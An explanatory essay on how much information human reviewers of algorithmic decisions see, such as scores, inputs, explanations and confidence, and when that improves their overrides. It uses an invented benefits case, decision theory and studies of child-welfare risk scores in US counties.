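# What Reviewers Can See Behind an Algorithm's Output: Inputs, Features and Uncertainty

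## What a reviewer of an algorithmic output can be shown

Many public bodies, hospitals and firms use algorithms to sort cases, and have a person check the result before anyone acts on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that marks suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist or emergency doctor then decides what to do for the patient. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers in Poland into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers at the employment service had the formal power to change the category.

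The *reviewer* is the person who must accept, change or reject the output in a single case. The *developer* builds the system, and is also the vendor if it sells the system. The *deployer* uses the system on people. Reviewers work with very different amounts of information. One sees only a coloured mark beside a name, while another can open the file, see which facts pushed the result up, and read a warning that the software performs badly on children.

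Lawmakers rely heavily on the reviewer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires developers of high-risk systems to supply them in a form that lets overseers understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, after a postponement that the law firm Cuatrecasas describes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 14 doesn't specify what a reviewer must be shown to be able to do these things, and it is easy to appoint a reviewer who can't do them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, describes people who formally take part in decisions but do little more than rubber-stamp them.

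### One claim, from payslip to screen

An invented case helps show where information is lost. Marta Keller rents a flat, works part-time in a warehouse and receives a housing supplement from her city. Her employer pays her €960 every four weeks. With thirteen paydays a year, she earns an average of €1,040 a month, and she correctly reports that figure on her claim form. In May she is paid twice, on the 1st and the 29th.

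The *source records* are her two payslips. Each shows a date, an amount and the term "4-weekly". Anyone who read them side by side would immediately understand what happened in May, but they stay in the employer's payroll system and the city's software never receives them.

The software receives a monthly total from the tax authority, €1,920 for May. This is an *input*, a data value about the case. The city adds three more inputs from its own files: the declared income of €1,040, two changes of address in the past two years, and fourteen months since the last full check of the claim. All four values are accurate. But the transfer omits the paydays and the pay cycle, so nobody later in the process can tell whether the total was one large payment or two ordinary ones.

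The developer then turns inputs into *features*, the form the model uses. One of them is an "income gap", the share by which reported earnings exceed declared earnings, or zero if they don't. For Keller in May it is (1,920 − 1,040) / 1,040, or 0.85. In each of the other eleven months it would be zero. A reviewer who saw only the ratio couldn't work out the two euro amounts behind it.

The model in this example is a small one, a weighted sum. The developer chose the weights to fit past claims in which investigators had or hadn't found an overpayment:

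z = −3.0 + 2.4 × (income gap) + 0.5 × (address changes) + 0.03 × (months since last check)

For Keller, the sum is −3.0 + 2.04 + 1.00 + 0.42 = 0.46. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts the sum, z, into 0.61, the model's estimate of the probability that the city has overpaid her. The sum has so few terms that the city could show all of it on the reviewer's screen. Many models in use are far too large for that, and their developers need separate techniques to estimate what drove a result.

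The developer then converts the probability into a *score*, the number or category that the reviewer's office works with, by dividing the range of probabilities into twenty equal bands. A probability of 0.61 falls in band 13. Every claim that scores 12 or higher gets a *flag*, which marks it for checking. The city chose this threshold because it yields roughly as many cases as its investigators can handle. The flag doesn't show how far a score is above the threshold, so a 12 and a 20 look alike. A claim below the threshold, such as an 11, goes through without any reviewer seeing it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI assurance in public services, makes the general point that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are.

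An officer opens her queue and sees only "Keller, M. Housing supplement. Possible overpayment." The information behind the alert still exists, but it is held elsewhere. The payslips are with the employer, the monthly total is in the tax feed, the ratio and the weights are on the developer's server, and the reason for the threshold is in a policy memo. Gaube and colleagues list such scattering, along with delay and concealment, among the things that make monitoring worse.

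### The kinds of access

The city could show its officer more. The table sets out the options, with what each would put on the screen in Keller's case.

| Kind of access | On the screen for Keller | Question the officer can take up |
|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | "Possible overpayment" | Which case needs a look? |
| Score | 13 out of 20 | How does it rank against other cases? |
| Input values | May earnings €1,920; declared €1,040; 2 moves; 14 months since check | Is the data right? |
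| Features that weighed most | Income gap, then address changes, then time since last check | What drove this? |
| Confidence | 61% | How sure is it? |
| Known failure conditions | "Unreliable where pay is not monthly" | Does it work for people like this? |
| Source records | Two payslips, €960 each, 1 and 29 May, "4-weekly" | What actually happened? |

A screen can show some of these without the others. It can list the top features and omit their values, or give only a confidence figure. *Questioning the AI* (2020) introduced a longer list of such questions, called a "question bank", for designers of explainable AI. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) gives its categories, which include input, output, performance, why, why not, and what if.

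An officer who sees only a flag can either investigate the whole claim from scratch or accept the flag. A score helps her decide which claims to check first, but only if she knows its scale, which the number alone doesn't show. In this city, 13 means a probability of 60 to 65%, but in another it might mean only that the claim ranks above 60% of all claims. If that other city overpays one claim in twenty, most claims scored 13 there would be correct.

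Input values let the officer compare what the model received with what she knows or can find out, but they can also mislead her. If she sees €1,920 next to €1,040, she might well conclude that Keller hid half her income, and the flag would look stronger than it did before. The value is copied correctly from the tax feed, but the interpretation is wrong, and the inputs contain nothing that would reveal the mistake.

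A ranked list of features is one form of *explanation*, meaning any account shown to the reviewer of why the model gave this output. It would direct the officer to Keller's income rather than her addresses. A "what if" control would also show that setting the income gap to zero lowers the sum to −1.58, the probability to 17% and the score to 4, which removes the flag, so the flag depends on that one feature. Whether the feature measures what its name suggests is a separate question. The EDPS warns that explanation tools tend to clarify a system's routine workings but may not reveal its limits in unusual cases, where a human check matters most.

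*Confidence* is the model's stated probability that its output is right. In Keller's case it is the score before it is divided into bands; a system that labels a scan "bleed" or "no bleed" would report it separately from the label. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether outputs appear with such a figure. The figure is useful only if it has good *calibration*, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Of a hundred claims scored at 61%, for example, about sixty-one should turn out to be overpayments.

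Even then it can be wrong for a particular claimant. Suppose the developer's tests showed good calibration over all claims, but when the employer paid every four weeks, only 20 in every 100 claims at this level were real overpayments. Keller's screen would still show 61% for one of those claims. The four-week pay cycle is then a *failure condition*, a circumstance in which the system is known to perform badly, and the separate figures for each pay cycle are an example of *subgroup performance*.

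Deployers can tell reviewers about such limits in training, where the EDPS checklist puts known failure cases, or at the moment of decision, when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for confidence, drivers and limits to be available. An officer who heard about pay cycles on a course in January has to remember them in May. A warning about a group is also of little use if she can't tell who belongs to it, and the tax feed discarded the fact that Keller's employer pays every four weeks.

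That leaves the source records, which would settle Keller's case in a minute. But reading records takes time, and an officer who does so is really deciding the claim again rather than checking an algorithm. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes EU guidance under which a human review of an automated decision should include a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data". Under the EDPS checklist, however, the interface should mask sensitive data that the review doesn't strictly need. Both are reasonable, but somebody has to decide in advance what a review needs, and a designer would probably leave out a detail like the pay cycle on a payslip.

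Reviewers can also miss or misinterpret information that is on the screen. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant cue is available and that the person notices it and interprets it correctly. An officer could have the payslips open and miss the words "4-weekly", or see them and not consider where four-weekly paydays fall in the calendar.

### What the claimant and the public can see

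Keller also has a separate claim to information. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The city could comply with a letter that a specialist at headquarters writes weeks later, using weights and records that the officer never saw. Conversely, the officer might have every row of the table in front of her while Keller learns only that her payment has stopped.

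Explanations for reviewers and for the people affected by a decision overlap a good deal. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, which is about explaining decisions to the people they affect, includes the reasons for a decision, the data that went into it and the steps taken to make it fair. An officer could use all of that, but she also has to ask whether the system performs well enough, which is a large part of a reviewer's work. *Information That Matters* (2024), which adapted the question bank for people affected by algorithmic decisions, left that question out on the grounds that it requires specific knowledge.

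Public transparency is a separate matter, because it doesn't change what the reviewing officer sees. A city can publish its model's purpose, data sources and even weights. A journalist might then find the flaw with four-weekly pay and write about it, but the officer's queue would still show "Possible overpayment". A public register also couldn't include the payslips that would clear Keller, because they are private.

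### Overrides and automation bias

An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the algorithm's output. The officer follows the flag if she suspends Keller's supplement and overrides it if she clears the claim. Since the city owed Keller every euro it paid her, clearing the claim would be a *corrective override*, an override of an output that was wrong. If the next claimant in the queue has concealed a second job, clearing his claim would also be an override, but a mistaken one.

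To override an output well, a reviewer needs sufficient knowledge of the situation and the ability to make a relevant change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls these "epistemic access" and "causal power". An officer who can read the payslips but can't clear a flag without a manager's signature has knowledge but little causal power, and showing her more information won't give her more.

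*Automation bias* means following an output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of it, in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The EDPS uses the term more broadly, to cover anyone who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The narrower sense is more useful here because it depends on what evidence the reviewer could see. An officer who sees only the flag and suspends Keller's payment has not shown automation bias in this sense, because the screen offered no contrary evidence. An officer who could have opened the payslips with one click and didn't has shown it. The two decisions look identical from outside, but more access might help only the first officer.

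It might also change behaviour without improving it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrow a distinction from signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish signals from noise. *Sensitivity* is how well someone can detect errors, and *response bias* is how readily they report one, given the same apparent evidence.

Suppose an officer reviews a hundred flagged claims, of which forty were flagged wrongly. Seeing only the flags, she clears twenty claims, eight of them rightly, which is no better than chance. The city then gives her a screen with more detail. The detail may make her suspicious of every flag, so that she clears fifty claims, twenty of them rightly. She then overrides far more often but no more accurately, and the city ends up with more bad decisions than if she had accepted every flag. The detail may instead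 make her trust the flags more, so that she clears only five claims, two of them rightly. Or she may still clear twenty, but now eighteen of them rightly. She has more access in all three cases, but gains sensitivity only in the last. For every row of the table, the central question is therefore whether seeing that information makes reviewers' overrides more accurate or only changes how often they override.

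## When extra information can improve an override

Let p be the share of cases in which a model's output is right. The reviewer overrides a share h of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones. In a yes/no task, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer, so the final decision is right when she follows a right output or overrides a wrong one:

final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

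The model alone would score p, so the reviewer adds (1 − p)h − pf, the errors she corrects minus the errors she introduces. She improves on the model only if (1 − p)h is greater than pf. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) do the same accounting in a different notation. They call it "complementarity" when decisions are better with the human than without.

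The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. h has to be more than 2.3 times f at p = 0.7, and more than 19 times f at p = 0.95. In the second case, an officer who overturns 3% of the right outputs must catch 57% of the wrong ones to break even.

Suppose a city's software flags 1,000 benefit claims as overpaid, and 700 of the flags are right. With the present screen, officers override half of the wrong flags and a tenth of the right ones, so 78% of final decisions are correct. The city then adds an explanation that makes officers more trusting of the flags. The share of wrong flags they override, h, falls to 0.3, and the share of right flags they override, f, falls to 0.06. They now overturn 42 right flags instead of 70, and a city that tracked only this number would see an improvement. But they also correct only 90 wrong flags instead of 150, and accuracy falls to about 75%. Each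 override is as likely to be right as before, about 68%, but officers make fewer of them.

| Effect of the screen | h | f | Wrong flags corrected | Right flags overturned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers follow every flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Present screen | 0.5 | 0.1 | 150 | 70 | 78% |
| More trusting | 0.3 | 0.06 | 90 | 42 | 74.8% |
| More suspicious | 0.7 | 0.2 | 210 | 140 | 77% |
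| Better at telling flags apart | 0.7 | 0.06 | 210 | 42 | 86.8% |

More trust can also raise accuracy, even when officers get no better at spotting errors. Officers who override a random fifth of all flags are right 62% of the time, and halving that rate raises their accuracy to 66%. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore argue against judging an explanation by accuracy alone. Override rates alone are not enough either. If officers start at 78% accuracy, a screen that helps them catch 30 more wrong flags and a screen that stops them from overturning 30 right ones both raise accuracy to 81%, but the first increases overrides and the second reduces them.

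Only the last row of the table shows a large gain in sensitivity. Explanations don't reliably produce such a gain. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them.

An officer who would have cleared a claim anyway still counts towards h as much as one who noticed that the flag was wrong. For this reason, 10 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compare people's decisions before and after the advice. The model alone may also be too easy a standard. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the human and model together with whichever of them does better alone. If officers would be right 80% of the time using only the files, 78% with the model is a poor result.

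### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but their consequences differ. An officer who follows a wrong flag stops the payment of someone entitled to it, while one who overrides a correct flag lets an overpayment continue. If the harm from the first mistake is a and from the second is b, the officer improves on the model when (1 − p)h × a is greater than pf × b.

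If the city considers a wrongful stop twice as bad as a missed overpayment, it should prefer the "more suspicious" screen, even though that screen is slightly less accurate than the present one. Wrongful stops would fall from 150 to 90, while missed overpayments would rise from 70 to 140. With each wrongful stop counted as two missed overpayments, the weighted total of errors would fall from 370 to 320.

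How sure an officer must be before overriding a flag also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let q be the probability that the flag is wrong, a the harm of a wrongful stop, and b the harm of overriding a correct flag. She should override when q is greater than b / (a + b). This threshold is one half when the two harms are equal and one third when a wrongful stop is twice as bad. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a medical example in which a biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and leaving the patient alone scores a fixed amount in between, such as 0.5. The doctor should order the biopsy when the probability of disease exceeds that amount. Doctors may reasonably set the amount differently for younger and older patients. When the right amount is in doubt, the paper proposes a worst-case calculation over all possible thresholds.

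### The value of information

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of the best possible decision. The calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each possible signal occurs with each outcome.

Suppose an algorithm flags 100 claims, 70 of them real overpayments, and both kinds of mistake count equally. Without further information, the officer's best policy is to follow every flag, which gives 70 right decisions. Now suppose she can also see how often each claimant is paid. Of the 25 claimants on a four-week cycle, only 5 were overpaid, compared with 65 of the other 75. Her best policy is now to clear those 25 and follow the remaining flags, which gives 20 + 65 = 85 right decisions, 15 more than without knowing the pay cycle.

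Extra information can be true and relevant without improving an officer's decisions. Suppose half the claimants applied on paper and half online, and that 60% of the paper flags and 80% of the online flags are right. Knowing how a claimant applied doesn't change the officer's decision, because the flag is more likely to be right than wrong in both groups. But if a wrongful stop is twice as bad as a missed overpayment, a 40% chance of error is enough to justify clearing the paper claims, so knowing how a claimant applied does improve her decisions.

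Explanations are hard to classify in this scheme. In Marta Keller's case, an officer with the inputs and the weights could work out for herself how much each feature added to the sum, so a ranked list of those amounts would give her no new information.

Guo and colleagues prove that any explanation that is a function of a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal reviewer who already has both. The theory calls such an explanation a "garbling" of the inputs and output, meaning it is at best equally informative. The output itself is also redundant for an ideal reviewer who has all the inputs. An ideal reviewer knows how inputs and outputs relate to the truth, which is more than knowing the model's weights. A feature list does give new information to an officer who sees only a flag, because it reveals something about inputs that the screen doesn't show.

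If we expect explanations to help people who can already see the inputs, we are therefore assuming that those people miss some of the information in them. That seems safe to assume. Guo and colleagues describe reviewers who take in only a blurred version of the case, and these reviewers may find a list of important features easier to use than the raw data. Others have the right beliefs but choose erratically, perhaps for lack of time, and they can check whether the highlighted features fit their own understanding before they accept the output. A reviewer who knows nothing about how features or outputs relate to the truth has no basis for using explanations in either way, and would need more direct information, such as the probability that the output is correct.

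### Broken legs

Even an ideal reviewer benefits from facts that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should override the formula, however well it works in general.

The term "4-weekly" on Keller's payslips is a broken leg in this sense. Even an officer who knew all the weights would still need the payslip. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) argues more generally that whenever people have information a model lacks, the two together could outperform either alone.

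But the extra fact helps only if it is strong enough to reverse the decision and the officer can recognise which facts are that strong. If she also clears claimants because they sounded sincere on the phone, she may well raise f as much as h.

An explanation can help a reviewer find a broken leg, a decisive fact the model lacks, even if the explanation doesn't mention it. For instance, it might prompt Keller's officer to check the payslips. Guo and colleagues allow that a signal that conveys little about the case itself, such as a note that the model is unreliable, can be useful if it leads people to make better use of what they know privately.

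They also propose a test of whether reviewers have such private knowledge. It compares how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the model's inputs alone and with the reviewers' decisions added. If adding the decisions improves the result, the reviewers know something that the inputs don't contain. A city could run this test on past claims if it knew which ones were overpaid.

### Estimating an explanation's potential

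The same 2025 framework compares three quantities. The *theoretic value* is the best score anyone could get with the case information, minus the best score without it. It doesn't depend on the explanation, and if it is small, no explanation will help much on that task. The *human-complementary value* is the part of this potential gain that people haven't used. To estimate it, researchers have people decide without the explanation, then calculate how well an ideal agent could do knowing only those decisions, and subtract that from the best possible score. The *behavioural value* is the difference the explanation makes in an experiment.

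Guo and colleagues applied this to two published experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their decisions without an explanation contained only about a fifth of the available value, which left much room for improvement, and explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people's decisions already contained, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

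The pattern fits the theory, and according to the paper, the framework would have predicted the second result. But the paper reanalyzed studies whose results were already known. Also, the 7-point gain in the hotel experiment came from highlighting words at random, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with what the explanations contained.

The ideal score is also hard to estimate. Every review is a unique text, so an ideal agent that memorised the data would score 100%. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar texts, but the benchmark then depends on how they group them. The method also requires the true answers. A welfare office typically has those only for claims that somebody investigated, and those claims may not resemble the rest.

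### Choosing which features to show

Officers rarely have time to read every input, so a designer has to decide which ones to display. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that makes this choice separately for each case. It has access to all the features, reveals the values of at most k of them, and gives no recommendation. The human fills in the missing features as best she can and then decides.

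When a reviewer sees only some of the features, the effect depends largely on how she fills in the rest. A *naive* reader accepts the values shown and assumes that the hidden features are what they usually are in cases with those values. A *sophisticated* reader knows the selection rule and also considers why the algorithm selected those features. If the screen shows a change of address but not income, the sophisticated reader may infer that the income was unremarkable.

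One of the paper's examples, with numbers filled in, shows how much the two readers' errors can differ. One feature is 0 or 1, the other is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may show only one feature. It shows the first if the two add up to an odd number, and otherwise the second. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first feature is 1 knows that the sum is odd, so the second must be 0. She can always work out both values. The naive reader fills in the hidden feature's average, 4.5 or 0.5, and her mean squared error is 10.25. If the algorithm always showed the second feature, her error would be 0.25.

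Guo and Spiess call this loss the "price of complexity". They also describe a "price of simplicity", which arises when a rule designed for naive readers leaves sophisticated ones far worse off than they could be. Both losses can be arbitrarily large. Computing the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even with yes/no features and only one to show, which means that no known method stays manageable as the problem grows. For naive readers, a computer can try every combination if only a few features can be shown. With 43 features and up to three on the screen, that is about 13,000 combinations per case. When yes/no features are independent and the aim is to convey the whole case, the best rule for a naive reader is to show the most surprising values.

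Showing an officer more true information can also make her estimates for a particular claim less accurate. Suppose a claim contains a pay-cycle error, an address error or neither, with equal probability, and never both. Keller's neighbour has a claim with neither. An officer who sees nothing gives each error a probability of one third, for a total squared error of 2/9. If the screen shows her only that there is no pay-cycle error, she raises the probability of an address error to one half, and her total squared error rises to 1/4.

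The paper tests these ideas on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, with a simulated naive reader who estimates each home's value and characteristics. On a scale where showing nothing gives an error of 1, showing the same feature for every home cuts the error to 0.76 at best, and choosing one feature separately for each home cuts it to 0.39. Showing ten features chosen separately for each home gives an error of 0.16, lower than the 0.24 from showing all 43.

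These gains probably overstate what a benefits office could expect. The simulated algorithm had each home's owner-reported value. It couldn't show the reader that value, but it chose features according to how close they would bring the reader's estimate to it, which is how ten features could produce a better estimate than all 43. Software that flags benefit claims couldn't select features this way because it doesn't have the true answer about which claimants were overpaid. The readers were also simulated, and the sophisticated one did slightly worse than the naive one on the actual homes, apparently because its more elaborate inferences relied on an imperfect statistical model of the housing market.

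The main model also assumes that the designer and the reader want the same thing and that the reader knows how features are distributed in the population. Guo and Spiess discuss relaxing both assumptions but leave most of that work for later. They do prove that a selection rule optimal for a sophisticated reader with no private information also has the best worst-case performance when she might have some, but the proof doesn't carry over to naive readers. The algorithm can still choose only among the features it has, so it could never show Keller's officer the term "4-weekly".

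## Deciding with a score and little else

Child-protection agencies in the United States can't investigate every report of abuse or neglect, so staff have to decide, often within minutes, which families get a visit. A wrong decision may leave a child in danger or put a family through a frightening inquiry needlessly. Several counties now give these staff a score from 1 to 20, with no reasons for it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used such a tool since 2016. Its research summary (Allegheny County, 2024) lists Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas as other users.

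The Colorado tools described below estimate the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, which is not a direct measure of danger. They base this estimate on old records and use nothing from the new report. The reviewers have just read that report, so they always have important information that the model doesn't use.

### Triage meetings in Douglas County

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed what caseworkers in Douglas County said to each other while they made these decisions. The county filmed 52 triage meetings soon after it introduced its tool, and the 41 surviving recordings cover 207 referrals (incoming reports). The county had randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, so only some of the discussions involved a score.

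The model used 460 predictors drawn from child-welfare and public-benefits records. The left side of the screen showed the score and a dial marking its place on the scale. A chart in the middle showed the predicted removal rate at every score, which was less than 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The screen did not show any features or input values.

All caseworkers attended three hours of mandatory training. They learned that the score was based on historical records, not the current referral, and that no score required a particular decision. The training didn't cover the technical details. Some caseworkers later admitted that they hadn't read the materials, and some didn't know which records the model used or what the scores meant.

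Teams spent about twelve minutes on each referral. They looked up the family's earlier contact with the agency and the parents' criminal records, read the new report, and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this initial discussion and were then supposed to weigh it in their final decision.

By that point caseworkers usually had a score in mind, and sometimes they made a game of guessing it. One guessed 8 and heard that the score was 15. The caseworker asked about the family's history, learned that it wasn't too bad, and stuck with 8.

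The team's main theory was that a long history meant a high score, which was reasonable for a model built on past records. But they also expected parents' criminal records to count. The team could see those records and the model could not, a difference that Eiermann and colleagues say the team largely overlooked in its discussions. One caseworker attributed a probably low score to the family having only a drink-driving charge in its past, though the model may never have received that charge.

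Teams responded to a score differently depending on whether it agreed with the view they had already formed. When it agreed, they moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. This is a weakness because a wrong score that matched a wrong first impression would have gone unnoticed.

Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One team that was torn over a complicated referral opened the score and found an 8, which did not help it decide. A caseworker in another discussion called a 12 "a very neutral number". The chart of removal rates might have helped, because a team could have chosen a level of risk that justified an investigation and looked up the matching score. No team did this or discussed the percentages. The researchers suggest that the score was more prominent than the percentages, or that the percentages differed too little in the middle of the scale to seem meaningful.

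When a score contradicted the team's judgment, caseworkers looked for reasons to discount it. Some reasons were sound. The model didn't use the current referral, so its score couldn't reflect a recent injury or a divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. Other reasons were guesses, for example that the model gave heavy weight to alcohol abuse or to allegations involving young children. The team couldn't check these guesses because the screen didn't show what had driven the score.

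The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details, but a caseworker took the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously because of a score of 16. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

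The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no association. The coefficient was −0.02 per point (p = 0.72), a slope that chance alone could easily produce. But the estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.04, the data are consistent with the odds of an investigation falling by about 60%, or rising by about 80%, as the score goes from 5 to 15.

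The study is also limited to one county in the first months of a tool that the county has since updated, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts don't show what happened to the children, so we can't tell which scores the caseworkers were right to discount. The larger randomised trial in the same county found a modest effect in one direction. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, but no less likely to close low-risk ones.

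### Working out the model in Allegheny County

This guesswork doesn't necessarily fade with experience. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked, although it was about five years old. The county publishes documentation on the model but deliberately told its workers little, because designers and administrators feared that workers would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

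The workers investigated the tool themselves. They bet on scores before opening them and discussed surprising ones across the office. Some ran the tool twice on the same referral, with and without a particular relative, and compared the results. This crude version of a "what if" control can show how one relative's records affected one score, but workers could change few other inputs without making the case file less accurate.

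Some of the resulting beliefs were right, and others were wrong in ways that mattered:

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims score higher | Largely correct |
| More people on the report raise the score | True for parents, alleged victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it |
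| Welfare records raise the score | The model had not used them since November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The model had used it since 2018 |

A reviewer who misunderstands a score may discount it for a reason that doesn't apply. One supervisor argued that public assistance and a criminal record could raise a family's score without any sign that the child was in danger. The model no longer used welfare records, though the objection would be fair to one that did. Beliefs about the model could also affect its inputs. One worker, who thought that allegations counted toward the score, was reluctant to enter too many in case they raised it unfairly. Another saw a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this led some workers to distrust the tool altogether.

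Workers had better reasons for their judgments when they relied on what they knew about the family. One worker thought a score was high mainly because the records included the child's father. The worker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and colleagues overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative the model had no data on, and the office sent an investigator. This kind of checking may explain an earlier finding that Allegheny workers often overrode scores that the system had calculated wrongly.

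Workers sometimes followed the score for reasons other than trust. At 18 or above, the default was to investigate, and a supervisor who disagreed had to write a justification. Workers also knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode this default. Some said they went along with high scores against their own judgement. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. Perhaps the newer workers had less knowledge to weigh against the score, or felt less free to override it.

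Several workers wanted to know more. One call screener suggested showing the three biggest influences on each score so that the tool would feel less like an instruction.

### Evidence that a bare score can help

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) measured what happened to the children. Their randomised trial ran in another Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The software showed the score for some households and hid it for others, and a household normally stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Teams of about five caseworkers could look up the same records for both groups.

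The display was much like the one in Douglas County. It showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and, in a corner, the probability of removal, which was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The workers got no explanation of individual scores, but they knew the model's inputs and what it predicted. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Here too, they seem to have discussed only the score and ignored the percentage.

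In statewide hospital records, children in the group with scores had 21% fewer admissions with injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p = 0.068). Their index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

This is encouraging but not conclusive. All six measures improved, but none of the changes was significant at the 5% level on its own. The researchers had specified the six measures in advance but not the index that combines them. They found no significant change in repeat referrals or removals from home, although the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals.

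The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by following the scores. They investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the tool, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children selected with the score available, compared with 6% of those selected without it. Among children who scored 20 but whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the overall mean without the tool and only 0.1 above it with the tool (p = 0.070 for the difference). So when teams in this county saw a high score and chose not to investigate, the children mostly did no worse than average.

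The score improved these choices even though it only summarised records that the teams could already read. An ideal reviewer would gain nothing from it, as Guo and colleagues proved. But real teams had only minutes to search through a family's history, and the score may have spared them some of that work. Their notes suggest that this freed their attention for other details. With the score available, they mentioned siblings or custody more often, by 4.1 percentage points, and used more words that separated new events from old ones, by 4.3 points. The benefits were almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

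Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the score may have worked partly by reminding workers to think about family history, whatever the number was. Opening the tool doesn't seem to have been enough by itself. For 11% of the children in the score group, workers tried to see the score but it was temporarily unavailable, and those children fared about as well as the control group. This comparison doesn't show whether the score had to be accurate or whether any number would have helped.

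### Scores in the morning

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. The tool displayed each score with a colour, from green to red, and a label, from "very low" to "very high". Because of a technical constraint, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The full dataset has about 130,000 observations, each pairing a child with a referral, but the main comparisons use about 7,000 to 23,000 of them.

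The reported effects were small. When the score was available, teams accepted fewer of the lowest-risk referrals for any kind of follow-up, by about 4 to 6 percentage points, though the difference wasn't statistically significant with the fullest set of controls. Teams also sent more of the lower-risk cases they accepted to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. They didn't accept more high-risk referrals overall. The effects faded over time, even though staff consulted the tool more often.

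The labels themselves may have had a small influence. The researchers compared children with nearly identical risk on either side of each boundary between labels. Moving from orange to red was associated with more investigations, but most of the other boundaries made no difference.

I would put much less weight on this study than on the trial.

The paper describes a design that compares how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but also reports that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. The two kinds of meeting handled somewhat different cases. In the raw figures after the launch, morning teams accepted 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, but in the regressions, the score was associated with fewer acceptances. Vaithianathan belongs to the research centre that helped build the tools in Douglas County and in the trial by Grimon and Mills.

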